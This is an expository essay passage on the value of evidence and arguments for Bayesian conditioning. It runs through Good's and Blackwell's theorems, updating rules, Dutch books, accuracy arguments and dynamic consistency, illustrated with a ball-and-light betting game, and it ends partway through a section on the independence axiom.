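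One objection is that an agent can always tell what her evidence is. If this agent knew that her evidence was "52, 53 or 54", she could infer that the hand was at 53, because only that position produces it. Ahmed and Salow reply that a glance could not plausibly teach her anything so exact. They claim only to show that Good's theorem depends on a disputed claim about perception. The example also works only if she gives the three positions equal probability. If she gave 0.80 to the middle one and 0.10 to each neighbour, she would buy the winning bet every time. Ahmed and Salow conclude that the right advice is to "make your act depend on the answer to a question", and to look when looking is a way of doing that.

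### More information and less

Good compared having some evidence with having none, while the statistician David Blackwell, in papers of 1951 and 1953, compared one source of evidence with another. In his sense, an experiment is anything that produces signals with stated probabilities in each state, such as the light in the ball game. One experiment is at least as informative as a second if the second can be reproduced by adding noise to the first's signals, provided the noise does not depend on the state.

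A light that is right 65% of the time is less informative than one that is right 80% of the time. Someone who sees the 80% light can imitate the 65% light by tossing a coin each round, reporting the colour they see on heads and a colour at random on tails. The report is right with probability 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.65. Blackwell proved that adding noise to one experiment can reproduce another exactly when every Bayesian expected-utility maximiser, in every decision problem, does at least as well with the first as with the second. Good's theorem follows as a special case, because enough noise turns any experiment into an uninformative one.

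For many pairs of experiments, neither is better for every decision. Suppose a light never turns red for a blue ball, but turns red for only half of the red ones. With equal numbers of each colour, a player whose guess matches the light is right 0.25 + 0.50 = 0.75 of the time, so this light is worse for guessing than the 80% light. Now suppose the player is offered a bet that wins 1 if the ball is red and loses 10 if it is blue. Even a red signal from the 80% light leaves too high a chance of blue to accept, so that light is worth nothing here. A red signal from the other light makes red certain and comes a quarter of the time, so that light is worth 0.25.

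### An updating rule that information cannot hurt

A Bayesian always does at least as well with a more informative experiment. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, asks which other updating rules have this property. In his main example, restated here in terms of the ball, red and blue are equally likely at the start. The player can accept or refuse a bet that wins 20 if the ball is red and loses 30 if it is blue, so she should accept when the probability of red is above 0.60.

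Over-reacting to evidence is much more dangerous than under-reacting, when each is compared with having no evidence. Suppose a signal either rules out red or raises its probability to 0.5625, and the second happens eight times in nine. A Bayesian refuses the bet either way and gets 0. An agent who over-reacts and moves to 0.625 accepts the bet and loses 1.67 on average. An agent who under-reacts moves only part of the way from the prior to the Bayesian answer, and at worst she misses a good bet. Whitmeyer credits Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin (1997) and Luca Braghieri (2023) with showing that such an agent never does worse with some evidence than with none. So Good's assumption that the agent will condition is stronger than the first half of his theorem needs.

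More information can still hurt an agent who under-reacts. Suppose a player always moves her belief halfway to the Bayesian probability of red, and she sees the result of either a coarse experiment or a fine one. After the coarse experiment, the Bayesian probability of red is 0 with probability 1/3 and 0.75 with probability 2/3. The fine experiment splits the 0.75 case into two equally likely cases, in which the probability of red is 0.625 or 0.875. The table gives the expected payoffs, calculated with the correct probabilities. Its last two rows are for players who hold one fixed belief whatever they see.

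| How the player updates | Coarse experiment | Fine experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bayes' rule | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Halfway to the Bayesian answer | 5.00 | 4.58 |
| Always gives red 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Always certain of red | −5.00 | −5.00 |

The halfway player loses when the posterior is 0.625. She moves only to 0.5625, below the 0.60 she needs to accept, and turns down a bet worth 1.25. This never happened with the coarse experiment, because a posterior of 0.75 moved her to 0.625 and she accepted.

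Whitmeyer proves that this problem is almost universal. He considers rules that form the agent's new belief by applying the same distortion to the Bayesian answer in every experiment. He assumes that the agent chooses by her distorted belief, and he measures the results by the correct probabilities, as in the table. If there are at least three states and the distortion is continuous, only Bayes' rule and rules that never change the agent's belief guarantee that a more informative experiment never does worse in any decision problem.

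Distortion causes the difficulty by making the agent switch acts at the wrong probability. The halfway player accepts the bet only once the Bayesian probability of red reaches 0.70, because halfway from 0.50 to 0.70 is 0.60. At 0.70 the bet is worth 0.70 × 20 − 0.30 × 30 = 5, so her expected payoff jumps from 0 to 5. Extra information spreads out the Bayesian probabilities, and it can hurt her by moving one of them below 0.70. There is no jump for a Bayesian, who switches at 0.60, where the bet is worth 0, or for a player with a fixed belief, who never switches.

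To rule out the other distortions, Whitmeyer shows that wherever a rule gives a wrong answer, it must give the same wrong answer for all nearby Bayesian beliefs. Otherwise some decision problem would have a jump there. Since the rule is continuous, a region with one fixed wrong answer can meet a region of right answers only where the Bayesian belief equals that answer, which is a single point. With three states, the possible beliefs fill a triangle, and a single point can't divide a triangle into two regions, so the rule is wrong either everywhere or nowhere.

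When there are only two states, as in the ball game, beliefs lie on a line, and a single point can divide it. This makes some intermediate rules possible. For example, a player might follow Bayes' rule as long as it gives red a probability between 0.30 and 0.70, but stop at those limits. She does as well as a Bayesian in the bet above. But she would never accept a bet that needed red to have a probability above 0.80, just like a Bayesian who had forgotten that the bet was on offer.

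Whitmeyer finds the same pattern for any number of states when the decision problem is fixed. Suppose there are finitely many acts and none is weakly dominated, meaning that no act has an alternative that is never worse and sometimes better. If information never hurts the agent, she behaves like a Bayesian who overlooks some of her options, except possibly at beliefs that rule out a state. The agent who never changes her belief is the extreme case, since she behaves like a Bayesian who has noticed only one option.

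### Why passing the test is not enough

The test compares an agent's results under one experiment with her results under another, so an agent who always does the same thing gets the same results and passes. Passing doesn't guarantee good results, as the table shows. The halfway player fails even though her worst result is 4.58, while the player who stays at 0.50 passes and gets 0. The player who is always certain of red also passes, although she accepts a bad bet every time and would do better to refuse them all.

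Whitmeyer also gives a stricter test, which fixed beliefs fail. It also requires that whenever one experiment is strictly more informative than another, the agent does strictly better with it in at least one decision problem. Among rules that distort the Bayesian posterior in the same way for every experiment, only Bayes' rule passes, regardless of the number of states.

Rules outside that class can do better on these tests. For example, an agent might condition only on experiments that reveal the state completely and ignore all others. More information never hurts this agent, but it still fails the stricter test. Whitmeyer constructs a rule other than Bayes' rule that passes the stricter test. It caps how extreme a belief can become and relaxes the cap as the experiment gets more informative.

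The results also depend on whose probabilities we use to measure success. If the halfway player values each bet by her own distorted beliefs, she values the coarse experiment at about 0.83 and the fine one at about 1.46, so she prefers the fine one and would not notice that the extra information was costing her money. Whitmeyer proves that, by this measure, information never hurts if and only if the distortion is affine, as it is for a rule that always moves the agent the same fraction of the way.

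### Agents with more than one prior

Good's agent has a single joint prior, whereas Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, consider agents who have a set of joint priors and no view about which is right. Their example is a doctor deciding whether a patient has flu or tuberculosis. She knows how likely each disease is, and then she learns the patient's address. Tuberculosis may be more common in some parts of the city, but she has no idea which parts or by how much. Many doctors would disregard the address, and Grünwald and Halpern argue that this is often sensible.

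Their agent judges each plan by its highest expected loss across the priors in her set, and picks the plan for which this is lowest. Suppose that two thirds of the balls are red, a wrong guess is a loss of 1, and she has no idea how the light is related to the ball's colour. Her set contains every joint prior that gives red a probability of 2/3. If she always guesses red, her expected loss is 1/3 on all of them. No plan can guarantee a lower expected loss, because her set includes a prior on which the light is independent of the colour and therefore useless. Ignoring the light is therefore optimal.

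She does worse if she conditions on the light. After a red or a blue light, her updated priors give red every probability from 0 to 1, which statisticians call dilation. To limit the worst case she now has to guess by tossing a coin, which raises her expected loss to 1/2. She can foresee this before the light comes on.

She goes wrong by working out a new worst case after each signal. After a red light, she worries that balls are always blue when the light is red, and after a blue light, she worries the same about blue lights. The two worries can't both be right, because then no ball would ever be red.

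Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, give a general condition under which ignoring evidence is optimal when the loss depends only on the act and the state. If, for every prior in the agent's set, the set also contains a prior with the same distribution over states but with the evidence independent of the state, then some plan that ignores the evidence has the lowest possible worst-case loss. The doctor's and the player's sets both meet this condition, but the player's would no longer meet it if she learned that the light was right at least 80% of the time.

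The condition fails in the Monty Hall game-show problem. A contestant picks door 1 of three, and a car is equally likely to be behind each. The host, who knows where the car is, then opens door 2 or door 3 to reveal a goat and offers her the chance to switch to the remaining closed door. She doesn't know how he chooses when the car is behind door 1 and he could open either. If she ignores what he does, she sticks with a door chosen in advance and loses 2/3 of the time. If she switches, she loses only when the car is behind door 1, which is 1/3 of the time however the host chooses. The host never opens the door with the car behind it, so his choice is evidence about the car's location on every prior she considers possible. Her set of priors therefore contains no independence prior.

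With a small change to the problem, conditioning fails too. Suppose the contestant loses 1 for a wrong guess if she stays and 1.10 if she switches. Always switching is still the best plan, with an expected loss of about 0.37. But once the host has opened door 2, the probability of door 1 could be anything from 0 to 1/2, depending on his habits. If she then minimises her worst-case expected loss, she switches with a probability of only about 0.48, and the same is true if he opens door 3. Her expected loss is then about 0.52, which is better than the 0.67 from always staying but much worse than the best plan. She does worse because she guards against a host who opens door 2 whenever he can if she sees door 2 opened, and against one who opens door 3 whenever he can if she sees door 3 opened, even though no host could do both.

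Grünwald and Halpern prove that conditioning gives these agents the lowest worst-case loss if their set of probability distributions is what Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider call rectangular. A rectangular set contains every combination of its probabilities for the signals with its conditional probabilities after each signal, so a single distribution in the set can contain the worst cases after all the different signals.

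They also describe the problem as a game against a bookmaker who picks the prior. If he must choose before the signal, the player in the ball game should ignore the light. If he can wait until both of them have seen it, she should toss a coin. The signal then makes her worse off, because he can use it against her.

None of this contradicts Good, since an agent who replaced the set with a single prior she really believed should condition on everything. But people often adopt a prior for convenience. In one calculation in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, a signal is in fact unrelated to a state that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Wrongly predicting 0 brings a loss of 1, and wrongly predicting 1 brings a loss of 1.4. Someone who ignores the signal and always predicts 0 loses 0.50 on average. A Bayesian who starts with a uniform prior and has seen four earlier rounds finds a false pattern about 35%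 of the time, and loses about 0.57 on average. If the signal had revealed the state perfectly, she would have lost nothing, while the person who ignored it would still have lost 0.50.

### Declining to look, and looking without responding

Suppose the dealer in the original ball game, with equal numbers of red and blue balls, cuts the prize for a correct guess from 1 to 0.60 if he sees the player look at the light. Looking and then matching her guess to the light is worth 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48, while guessing without looking is worth 0.50. She should not look, even though looking is free in the ordinary sense and she would condition correctly on what she saw. Good's theorem does not apply because looking changes the payoffs of her acts. If she could look in secret, the light would be worth 0.30 again.

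But if she has already looked and the dealer has noticed, she has no reason to ignore the light. Following it is worth 0.48, while guessing red regardless is worth 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30. Her reason for not looking was the dealer's reaction, which ignoring the light afterwards does not undo.

An agent with a set of priors can have the opposite combination of attitudes. In the game where two thirds of the balls are red, a player who minimises her worst case after each signal expects to lose 1/2 if she looks at the light and 1/3 if she doesn't, so she would pay up to 1/6 not to see it. Teddy Seidenfeld regards this willingness to pay as a sign that her rule is flawed. A player who commits to red in advance has no reason to pay, because seeing the light won't change her choice.

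The unresponsive player also looks and then guesses red, but she has a single joint prior, under which seeing the light is worth 0.30. If she knows that she won't respond to it, she should pay nothing to see it. If she expects to condition on it, she may pay nearly 0.30. When she guesses red anyway, she is left with little more than 0.20 on average.

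## Arguments that a rational agent must condition

The unresponsive player who pays to see the light and then guesses red has wasted her money, but that alone does not make her irrational. When she guesses, she gives each colour a probability of 0.50, so red is as good a guess as blue. An argument that she is irrational has to connect what she does after the light comes on with what she thought before. Philosophers and economists have tried to make this connection in four ways, based on planning, betting, accuracy and preferences over time.

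### Planning

Good's theorem is about whether to look at evidence. Brown (1976), in *Conditionalization and Expected Utility*, applied similar reasoning to how an agent should respond to it. Suppose an agent knows that she will learn exactly one of several mutually exclusive propositions and then take whichever act is best by her new beliefs. Before she learns anything, she can choose a rule for updating her beliefs. By her present probabilities, conditioning has at least as high an expected utility as any other rule.

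The proof, which *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) gives in full, takes the possible observations one at a time. Write d(e) for the act that plan d prescribes after evidence e. The plan's expected utility is then a sum with one term for each observation:

EU(d) = Σ over e of [ P(e) × Σ over s of P(s given e) × u(d(e), s) ].

Each prescribed act appears in only one term, so changing what the plan prescribes after a red light does not affect the term for a blue light. The agent can therefore find the best plan by choosing the best act for each observation separately. Each term multiplies the value of every act by the same P(e), so the acts keep the order that the conditional probabilities give them. After each observation, then, the best plan prescribes an act that a conditioning agent would choose.

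In the ball game, suppose the player starts with a plan to always guess red and changes only the guess she makes after a blue light. The second term rises from 0.10 to 0.40, the first stays the same, and the new plan is the best one.

The sum splits this way only if what happens after one observation does not depend on what the plan prescribes after another. If the dealer based the payout after a blue light on what the player would have guessed after a red one, her red-light guess would appear in both terms, and she could not choose the two guesses separately.

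A rule can depart from conditioning without changing any guess. A player whose probability for the light's colour moves to 0.65 instead of 0.80 still guesses that colour, so she wins as often as a Bayesian. But if, after a red light, someone offers her a ticket for 0.70 that pays 1 if the ball is red, she refuses it, although by her joint prior it is worth 0.80. Whenever a rule gives a different probability from conditioning, some price lies between the two, so in some decision the rule does strictly worse.

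This counts against the unresponsive player if her plan was to stay at 0.50. It does not count against the sceptic, because every plan for the ball game is worth 0.50 under her joint prior. It also does not count against the updateless player, who already follows the best plan.

The argument is weaker against a player who planned to match the light but then didn't. Her plan was rational by the argument's standard, which rests on the assumption that she will carry it out. To criticise what she did after the light came on, we need a reason why she should still have followed her plan.

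### Betting over time

David Lewis tried to show that such a player has contradictory opinions. According to *Why conditionalize?* (Lewis 1999), he wrote his argument as a course handout in 1972, and Paul Teller presented it in print the following year with his permission. The handout itself appeared much later. Philosophers call Lewis's argument the diachronic Dutch book argument. A Dutch book is a set of bets that together guarantee a loss, and "diachronic" means the bets take place at different times.

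Here is Lewis's plan applied to the unresponsive player, who will give red a probability of 0.50 whichever light comes on. She is willing to buy or sell any bet at the price she thinks fair.

1. Before the light comes on, a bettor sells her a ticket for 0.80 that pays 1 if the ball is red. He will cancel the ticket and refund the price unless the light turns red. She thinks this is fair, because her probability of a red ball given a red light is 0.80.
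2. They both wait to see the light.
3. If it turns red, he buys a ticket on red from her for 0.50, which is now the price she thinks fair.

If the light turns blue, she gets her money back. If the light turns red, her two tickets cancel out, since she wins 1 on one and pays 1 on the other if the ball is red, and neither ticket pays if the ball is blue. She has paid 0.80 and received 0.50, so she has lost 0.30. She therefore risks a loss with no chance of a gain.

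A side bet makes the loss certain. Before the light comes on, the bettor also sells her a ticket for 0.15 that pays 0.30 if the light turns red. She thinks red has an even chance, so she considers the price fair.

| | Red light, red ball | Red light, blue ball | Blue light |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refundable ticket, bought at 0.80 | +0.20 | −0.80 | 0 |
| Ticket on red, sold at 0.50 | −0.50 | +0.50 | no sale |
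| Side bet on a red light, bought at 0.15 | +0.15 | +0.15 | −0.15 |
| Total | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.15 |

The loss of 0.15 is the 0.50 chance of a red light multiplied by the 0.30 gap between her two prices. If she instead over-reacted to the light, the bettor would reverse the trades, first buying the refundable ticket from her and then selling her a ticket on red.

The sceptic refuses the first ticket. She thinks the probability of a red ball would still be 0.50 after a red light, so she will pay at most 0.50 for the ticket. If the bettor lowers his price to 0.50, he makes nothing, because he later has to pay her 0.50 to buy a ticket back.

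The bettor can't exploit the updateless player either. She buys the refundable ticket for 0.80 but won't sell it at 0.50 after a red light, because she values the sale as part of a policy, and selling then would contribute 0.50 × (0.50 − 0.80) = −0.15.

The argument would prove little if bettors could also exploit agents who condition. Pettigrew (2019), in *What is conditionalization, and why should we do it?*, cites a theorem of Bruno de Finetti that rules this out. No such series of decisions can lead an agent who conditions to choose options that are sometimes worse than the alternatives and never better.

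Lewis's objection is that the player has "two contradictory opinions about the expected value of the very same transaction". He is not warning about swindlers, since a player who saw one coming could refuse to trade. Buying the refundable ticket for 0.80 has the same result, in every case, as waiting and buying an ordinary ticket on red for 0.80 if the light turns red. The player thinks this transaction is fair before the light comes on, but after a red light she thinks the ticket is overpriced by 0.30.

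However, she holds these two opinions at different times, and people often change their minds without contradicting themselves. The red light does not justify the change, because the player's earlier opinion already allowed for it. But if she denies that her earlier valuations should constrain her later ones, the bets alone don't show that she is wrong. Bacchus, Kyburg and Thalos (1988), in *Against Conditionalization*, reject the conclusion itself and argue that conditioning is not the only rational way to revise beliefs.

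A player who knows her own habits can also avoid the loss. Epstein, Noor and Sandroni (2008), in *Non-Bayesian updating*, model an agent who anticipates her departures from Bayes' rule when she makes plans. If the unresponsive player has such foresight and knows the bettor's intentions, she will refuse the refundable ticket because she can see that she would later sell at 0.50. Her habit still leaves her worse off. She would have to refuse the ticket even at 0.70, although on its own it would be worth 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.05 to her. She would also pay up to 0.30 for a machine that matched the light on her behalf.

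Lewis discusses an objection he credits to Gilbert Harman and to D. Kaplan, a student at Princeton. To choose between buying and selling, the bettor must know in advance which way the agent will depart from conditioning. If the agent doesn't know this, the bettor is using knowledge she lacks, and losing to someone better informed does not make her irrational. Lewis grants this, but replies that an agent who can't tell how some experience would change her beliefs is irrational in a different way.

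He uses the same point about superior knowledge to explain why an agent should condition on everything she learns and nothing more. A bettor who had seen the ball could take money from anybody, so a fair test can use only what the agent herself will know.

Lewis also restricts his advice to an idealised thinker who never mistakes her evidence and has already thought of every hypothesis. An ordinary person might divide her belief between three hypotheses and "none of the above", and then think of a fourth that is much better than the other three. Lewis says she would be wise to move some of her belief to it, even though she has had no new experience to condition on.

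### An exploiter who arrives after the signal

Lewis's bettor trades both before and after the light comes on. In *The Perils of Overreaction* (von Beringe and Whitmeyer, 2024), the exploiter makes offers only after the agent has seen a signal. He shares her prior and knows how she updates, but he does not see the signal. He offers her a set of options, and she can take one or decline and get 0. He wants to minimise her expected payoff, calculated in advance with the correct probabilities.

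An agent over-reacts if the Bayesian belief lies between her prior and her new belief. Suppose a player's probability for red moves to 0.90 after a red light and to 0.10 after a blue light, while a Bayesian's would move to 0.80 after a red light. The exploiter offers a bet that wins 3 if the ball is red and loses 17 if it is blue. After a red light, the player values the bet at 0.90 × 3 − 0.10 × 17 = 1 and accepts, although it is really worth 0.80 × 3 − 0.20 × 17 = −1. After a blue light she declines. She therefore loses 0.50 on average, and multiplying the stakes by a thousand raises her average loss to 500. The paper proves that this method works against any agent who over-reacts to a signal, provided that the Bayesian beliefs after the signal's different values satisfy a technical condition. With two colours, the condition limits the signal to two possible values.

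The same method fails against an agent who under-reacts. Suppose a player's probability that the ball is red moves only to 0.65 after a red light and to 0.35 after a blue one. To exploit her after a red light, the exploiter needs a bet that she values positively at 0.65 but that has a negative value at the correct probability, 0.80. Such a bet has to pay when the ball is blue, such as one that wins her 3 if it is blue and loses her 1.50 if it is red. After a red light she accepts this bet because she values it at 0.35 × 3 − 0.65 × 1.50 = 0.075, although its correct value is −0.60. But she also accepts it after a blue light, when its correct value is 2.10, so on average she gains 0.75. Von Beringe and Whitmeyer prove that no set of options can give an under-reacting agent a negative expected payoff.

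The unresponsive player under-reacts as much as possible. Except in exact ties, she makes the same choice after either light, so anything she accepts at 0.50 has an average value of at least 0.

Yet Lewis's bettor can take 0.15 from this same player every time, because he trades with her at two prices, the 0.80 she thinks fair in advance and the 0.50 she thinks fair after a red light. An exploiter who arrives late can trade with her only at 0.50, and he doesn't know which light she has seen. If he did, he could buy tickets on red from her after every red light and tickets on blue after every blue one, and gain 0.30 on average each time. Von Beringe and Whitmeyer point out that Lewis's bettor trades both before and after the signal and sees it for himself.

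Their result gives people a practical reason to prefer under-reacting to over-reacting. They suggest it may explain why people mostly under-react in experiments with clearly stated probabilities. The result does not show that under-reacting is rational, because an agent can avoid losses and still miss good bets.

It also doesn't show that everyone the latecomer can exploit is irrational. A player might condition perfectly but believe that 80% of the balls are red when only half are. After a red light she gives red a probability of 0.64 / 0.68, or about 0.94, when the correct figure is 0.80. She therefore accepts a bet that wins 1 if the ball is red and loses 9 if it is blue, which has an expected value of −1. An exploiter with the right prior can ruin her, but Lewis's bettor can't if he knows only what she knows, because her prices before and after the light are consistent.

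### Accuracy

So far, the player's beliefs have mattered only because they affected her choices. In *Justifying conditionalization*, Greaves and Wallace (2006) sought to justify an updating rule by the aims of belief itself, rather than by bets or other practical consequences. They proved that conditioning is the rule with the highest expected accuracy.

One common measure is the Brier score, which squares the difference between a probability and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. A low score is better. After a red light, a player who gives red a probability of 0.80 has an expected score of 0.80 × 0.04 + 0.20 × 0.64 = 0.16. If she adopts some other probability x, her expected score by the joint prior is

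0.80 × (1 − x)² + 0.20 × x² = 0.16 + (x − 0.80)².

The unresponsive player, who stays at 0.50, has an expected score of 0.25, and the player who moves to 0.65 has an expected score of about 0.18. The results are the same for the blue light, with the colours reversed. Unlike the planning argument, this one counts against the player at 0.65 even when no available bet would expose her mistake.

*Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* shows that the proof is Brown's with beliefs in place of acts. The proof needs one further assumption, that an agent with any probability function expects it to be more accurate than any other. The Brier score satisfies this assumption, but some natural measures of inaccuracy don't, such as the plain distance from the truth, without squaring. If a player gives red a probability of 0.80, her expected inaccuracy from adopting a probability of x instead is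 0.80 × (1 − x) + 0.20 × x, which is lowest when x is 1. She would therefore expect to be more accurate if she became certain of red.

The usual defence of the assumption is that, whatever probabilities we consider, someone might learn that they are the objective chances, and they would then be the only reasonable ones for her to have. A measure that favoured moving away from them would therefore favour something irrational. This defence is controversial.

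The accuracy argument does not count against the sceptic. Under her independence prior, the expected score is 0.25 + (x − 0.50)², so she does best to stay at 0.50. The updateless player can also accept the argument in full, because it is about what to believe and not about how to use beliefs in making choices. She may give red a probability of 0.80 after a red light and still value her options by their place in a policy.

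Pettigrew distinguishes three versions of the requirement to condition, which apply to an agent's plans, her dispositions and what she actually does, and asks which arguments support each version. If the unresponsive player planned to condition, she meets the requirement on plans, but she is not disposed to carry out her plan. Another player might be disposed to give red a probability of 0.80 after either light. If the light turns red, she does what conditioning requires, even though her disposition is absurd.

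Pettigrew observes that the standard arguments apply directly to plans and dispositions, and only indirectly to actual behaviour. Brown, like Greaves and Wallace, compares rules that an agent could adopt in advance. Lewis's bettor needs to know what the agent would do after a red light, so he exploits her dispositions.

The standard forms of the arguments also assume that the agent has only one response to each piece of evidence. Suppose a player tosses a coin after a red light and moves to 0.70 on heads and 0.90 on tails. If the bettor can offer bets only on the ball and the light, he cannot guarantee himself a profit, because she makes the same trades as a Bayesian who thinks the coin carries some information about the ball, and by de Finetti's theorem that Bayesian is safe from a guaranteed loss. But if she regards the coin as irrelevant, her expected score averages 0.17 over its two results,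 slightly worse than the 0.16 from conditioning. Pettigrew finds that one of the four arguments he examines always needs the assumption of a single response, while the other three need it on some ways of setting them up but not on others.

Hannes Leitgeb and Pettigrew give a different accuracy argument, which applies to an agent who already has the evidence. They argue that she should choose the belief with the highest expected accuracy, summing only over the possibilities that the evidence leaves open. With a suitable measure of accuracy, that belief is the one she would get by conditioning.

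Dmitri Gallow objected that someone who cares only about accuracy has no obvious reason to disregard the possibilities that the evidence excludes. Pettigrew came to agree, but later changed his mind. In *Reviving an old argument for Conditionalization*, Pettigrew (2023) replies that such a person cares how accurate her beliefs actually are, and she has learned from the evidence that the excluded possibilities are not actual. He also derives the method from simpler principles, including that an agent should prefer one option to another if it is better in every possibility compatible with the evidence.

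This principle would be much more contentious as a rule for action. The updateless player can agree that accuracy matters only in the actual world and still hold that other things about the branch her evidence has ruled out matter to her choices.

A reader's comment on the essay describes a rescuer who has not responded to her evidence. Ten miners are in one of two shafts, and the water is rising. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten, blocking the wrong one saves none, and blocking neither saves nine. The rescuer has evidence that the miners are in shaft A, but she was distracted and still gives each shaft a probability of 0.50. By her own probabilities, blocking shaft A saves five miners on average, so blocking neither maximises expected utility. But in every possibility compatible with her evidence, blocking shaft A is better. Pettigrew accepts that she should block shaft A, and that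 it can therefore be irrational to maximise expected utility with beliefs one ought to have revised. On this view, the unresponsive player also chooses irrationally, even though red is one of the best guesses by her current probabilities.

These accuracy arguments all use expected utility to compare beliefs. Lara Buchak's theory of risk relaxes this by letting a rational agent care more about bad outcomes. The agent values an act at its worst payoff plus each possible improvement on it, weighting an improvement of probability p by r(p) instead of p. With r(p) = p², an even chance of 10 or nothing is worth 0.25 × 10 = 2.5.

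Campbell-Moore and Salow (2020), in *Accurate Updating for the Risk-Sensitive*, ask how a risk-sensitive agent should update if she cares about accuracy. The Brier score is unsuitable because she would expect to improve her score by changing her credence even when she has learned nothing. At a credence of 0.80, she would expect to do better by moving to 0.64, and from there by moving to 0.50. Campbell-Moore and Salow therefore use other measures, on which whatever credence she has looks best to her by her risk-weighted standard.

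She should condition if she then compares beliefs only across the possibilities that the evidence leaves open, but a different plan can look better if she compares whole plans. In the example where the light never turns red for a blue ball and turns red for half of the red balls, conditioning gives a probability of 1/3 that the ball is red after a blue light. On one of the measures in the paper, a player with r(p) = p² would prefer in advance to make that probability about 0.27. The value of her plan no longer splits into a separate term for each observation, because the perfect accuracy she expects after a red light affects how much weight she gives to errors after a blue one.

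Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that this gives her no reason to move to 0.27 when the blue light actually comes on. They conclude that considerations of accuracy either support conditioning for risk-sensitive agents or have no bearing on how such agents should update.

### Preferences before and after the evidence

Economists usually argue for conditioning from preferences, without assuming anything about bettors or accuracy. Ghirardato (2002), in *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*, gives axioms for an agent who has a ranking of acts at the start and another after each event she might learn. At the start, her preferences have Savage's expected-utility form. Two premises then govern what happens when she learns an event E with positive prior probability:

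- Forward-looking choice: after learning E, she is indifferent between acts that have the same outcomes throughout E.
- Dynamic consistency: if two acts have the same outcomes outside E, she ranks them in the same order after learning E as before.

It follows that after learning E she maximises expected utility with the same utilities as before and with her original probabilities conditioned on E.

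For any acts f, g and h, fEh is the act that has the outcomes of f if E is true and those of h if E is false. The act gEh is defined the same way, with g in place of f.

1. After learning E, she is indifferent between f and fEh, and between g and gEh, because she is forward-looking. So she prefers f to g exactly when she prefers fEh to gEh.
2. Since fEh and gEh have the same outcomes outside E, dynamic consistency means that she prefers fEh to gEh now exactly when she did at the start.
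3. At the start, her preference between them depended only on the expected utilities of f and g given E, because h adds the same amount to both.

After learning E, she therefore ranks every pair of acts f and g as she would if she conditioned on E. By Savage's theorem, only one probability function fits all these rankings.

The theorem that Noor and Yang review explicitly assumes only dynamic consistency. It does not need forward-looking choice as a separate premise because, in their set-up, the agent's later preferences cover only acts that depend on the state of the world and not on which signal she might have seen. After a red light, for example, she cannot express a preference about what would have happened after a blue one.

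The unresponsive player is forward-looking but not dynamically consistent, because she abandons her plan when offered a small bonus for guessing red. The sceptic satisfies both premises.

An agent can also violate dynamic consistency without neglecting evidence. Siniscalchi (2011) notes that Bayesian updating guarantees dynamic consistency if the agent's attitude to risk does not change. More generally, her desires must stay the same, which rules out cases like Ulysses.

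Epstein and Le Breton (1993), in *Dynamically Consistent Beliefs must be Bayesian*, give a reason to think that the theorem's case for Bayesian updating does not depend on assuming expected utility. They drop the Sure Thing Principle, keep the rest of Savage's axioms and add dynamic consistency, and find that the agent must still update her beliefs by Bayes' rule. An agent who departs from expected utility in how she treats risk can therefore still face an argument for conditioning.

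If we drop dynamic consistency but keep forward-looking choice, the agent may adopt any probabilities after learning E, provided they rule out everything outside E. It may then use inertial updating, or leave the colours at even odds after every light. A weaker version of dynamic consistency can still rule out most of these responses. Asano and Kojima (2018), in *Consequentialism and Dynamic Consistency in Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, study agents whose degrees of belief need not add up to 1. They define two weaker forms of dynamic consistency and use them to derive two other existing updating rules, the Dempster–Shafer rule and the naive Bayes' rule.

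The case for conditioning therefore depends largely on why an agent should be dynamically consistent. Hanany and Klibanoff call dynamic consistency the primary justification for Bayesian updating, and point out that economists assume it whenever they treat a series of decisions as a single choice made at the start. But an agent who makes a single choice at the start is already committed to her plan, and the unresponsive player is not. To criticise her, a critic has to say that her earlier preferences should govern her later choices, or that she does badly by a standard she still accepts after the light comes on.

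Galanis (2019), in *Dynamic Consistency, Valuable Information and Subjective Beliefs*, notes that preferences sensitive to ambiguity (uncertainty about the probabilities) must violate one of the two premises, either forward-looking choice or dynamic consistency. The player who has no idea how the light is related to the ball has such preferences. If she updates every prior in her set and considers only what is still possible, she abandons her plan to guess red and tosses a coin. If she keeps to red because it belongs to the best plan, her choice after a red light depends partly on what she would have done after a blue one.

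Suppose an agent satisfies Savage's axioms at the start and gives up forward-looking choice but not dynamic consistency. After a red light, she may still care what would have happened if the light had been blue. But when two acts differ only in their outcomes after a red light, dynamic consistency requires her to rank them as she did at the start, and that ranking agrees with the conditional probabilities. The updateless player is an agent of this kind. Ghirardato's theorem gives her no reason to become forward-looking, because forward-looking choice is one of its premises. Peter Hammond used the same two premises, forward-looking choice and dynamic consistency, to argue for the independence axiom.

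## The independence axiom and the moment of updating

Write pX + (1 − p)Z for a lottery that yields X with probability p and Z otherwise, where X, Y and Z may themselves be lotteries. The independence axiom, which Hammond set out to derive, says that for any X, Y and Z and any p strictly between 0 and 1,

X is at least as good as Y if and only if pX + (1 − p)Z is at least as good as pY + (1 − p)Z.

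In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) distinguishes this version of independence from two weaker ones. The first forbids only reversals, so an agent that prefers X to Y must not prefer the mixture containing Y to the mixture containing X. The second requires the agent to prefer the mixture containing X, which also rules out indifference. Together with the other three axioms, the second version yields expected utility, but the first is too weak to do so. Yet many people's choices seem to violate even the first.

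### Two pennies to move a switch

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) defends the axiom with four gambles, adapted from an example by the economist Maurice Allais.

| Gamble | Prize |
| --- | --- |
| 1A | $1 million for certain |
| 1B | 90% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |
| 2A | 50% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing |
| 2B | 45% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |

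Most experimental subjects prefer 1A to 1B, and most subjects in a separate group prefer 2B to 2A. If a coin toss pays nothing on heads and leads to 1A on tails, the overall chances are those of 2A, and the same holds for 1B and 2B. Someone with both preferences therefore reverses her ranking when the same chance of winning nothing is mixed into each option.

No utility function fits both preferences. Let $0 have utility 0, $1 million utility 1 and $5 million utility v. Preferring 1A to 1B requires 1 > 0.90v, so v must be below 1.11, but preferring 2B to 2A requires 0.45v > 0.50, so v must be above 1.11.

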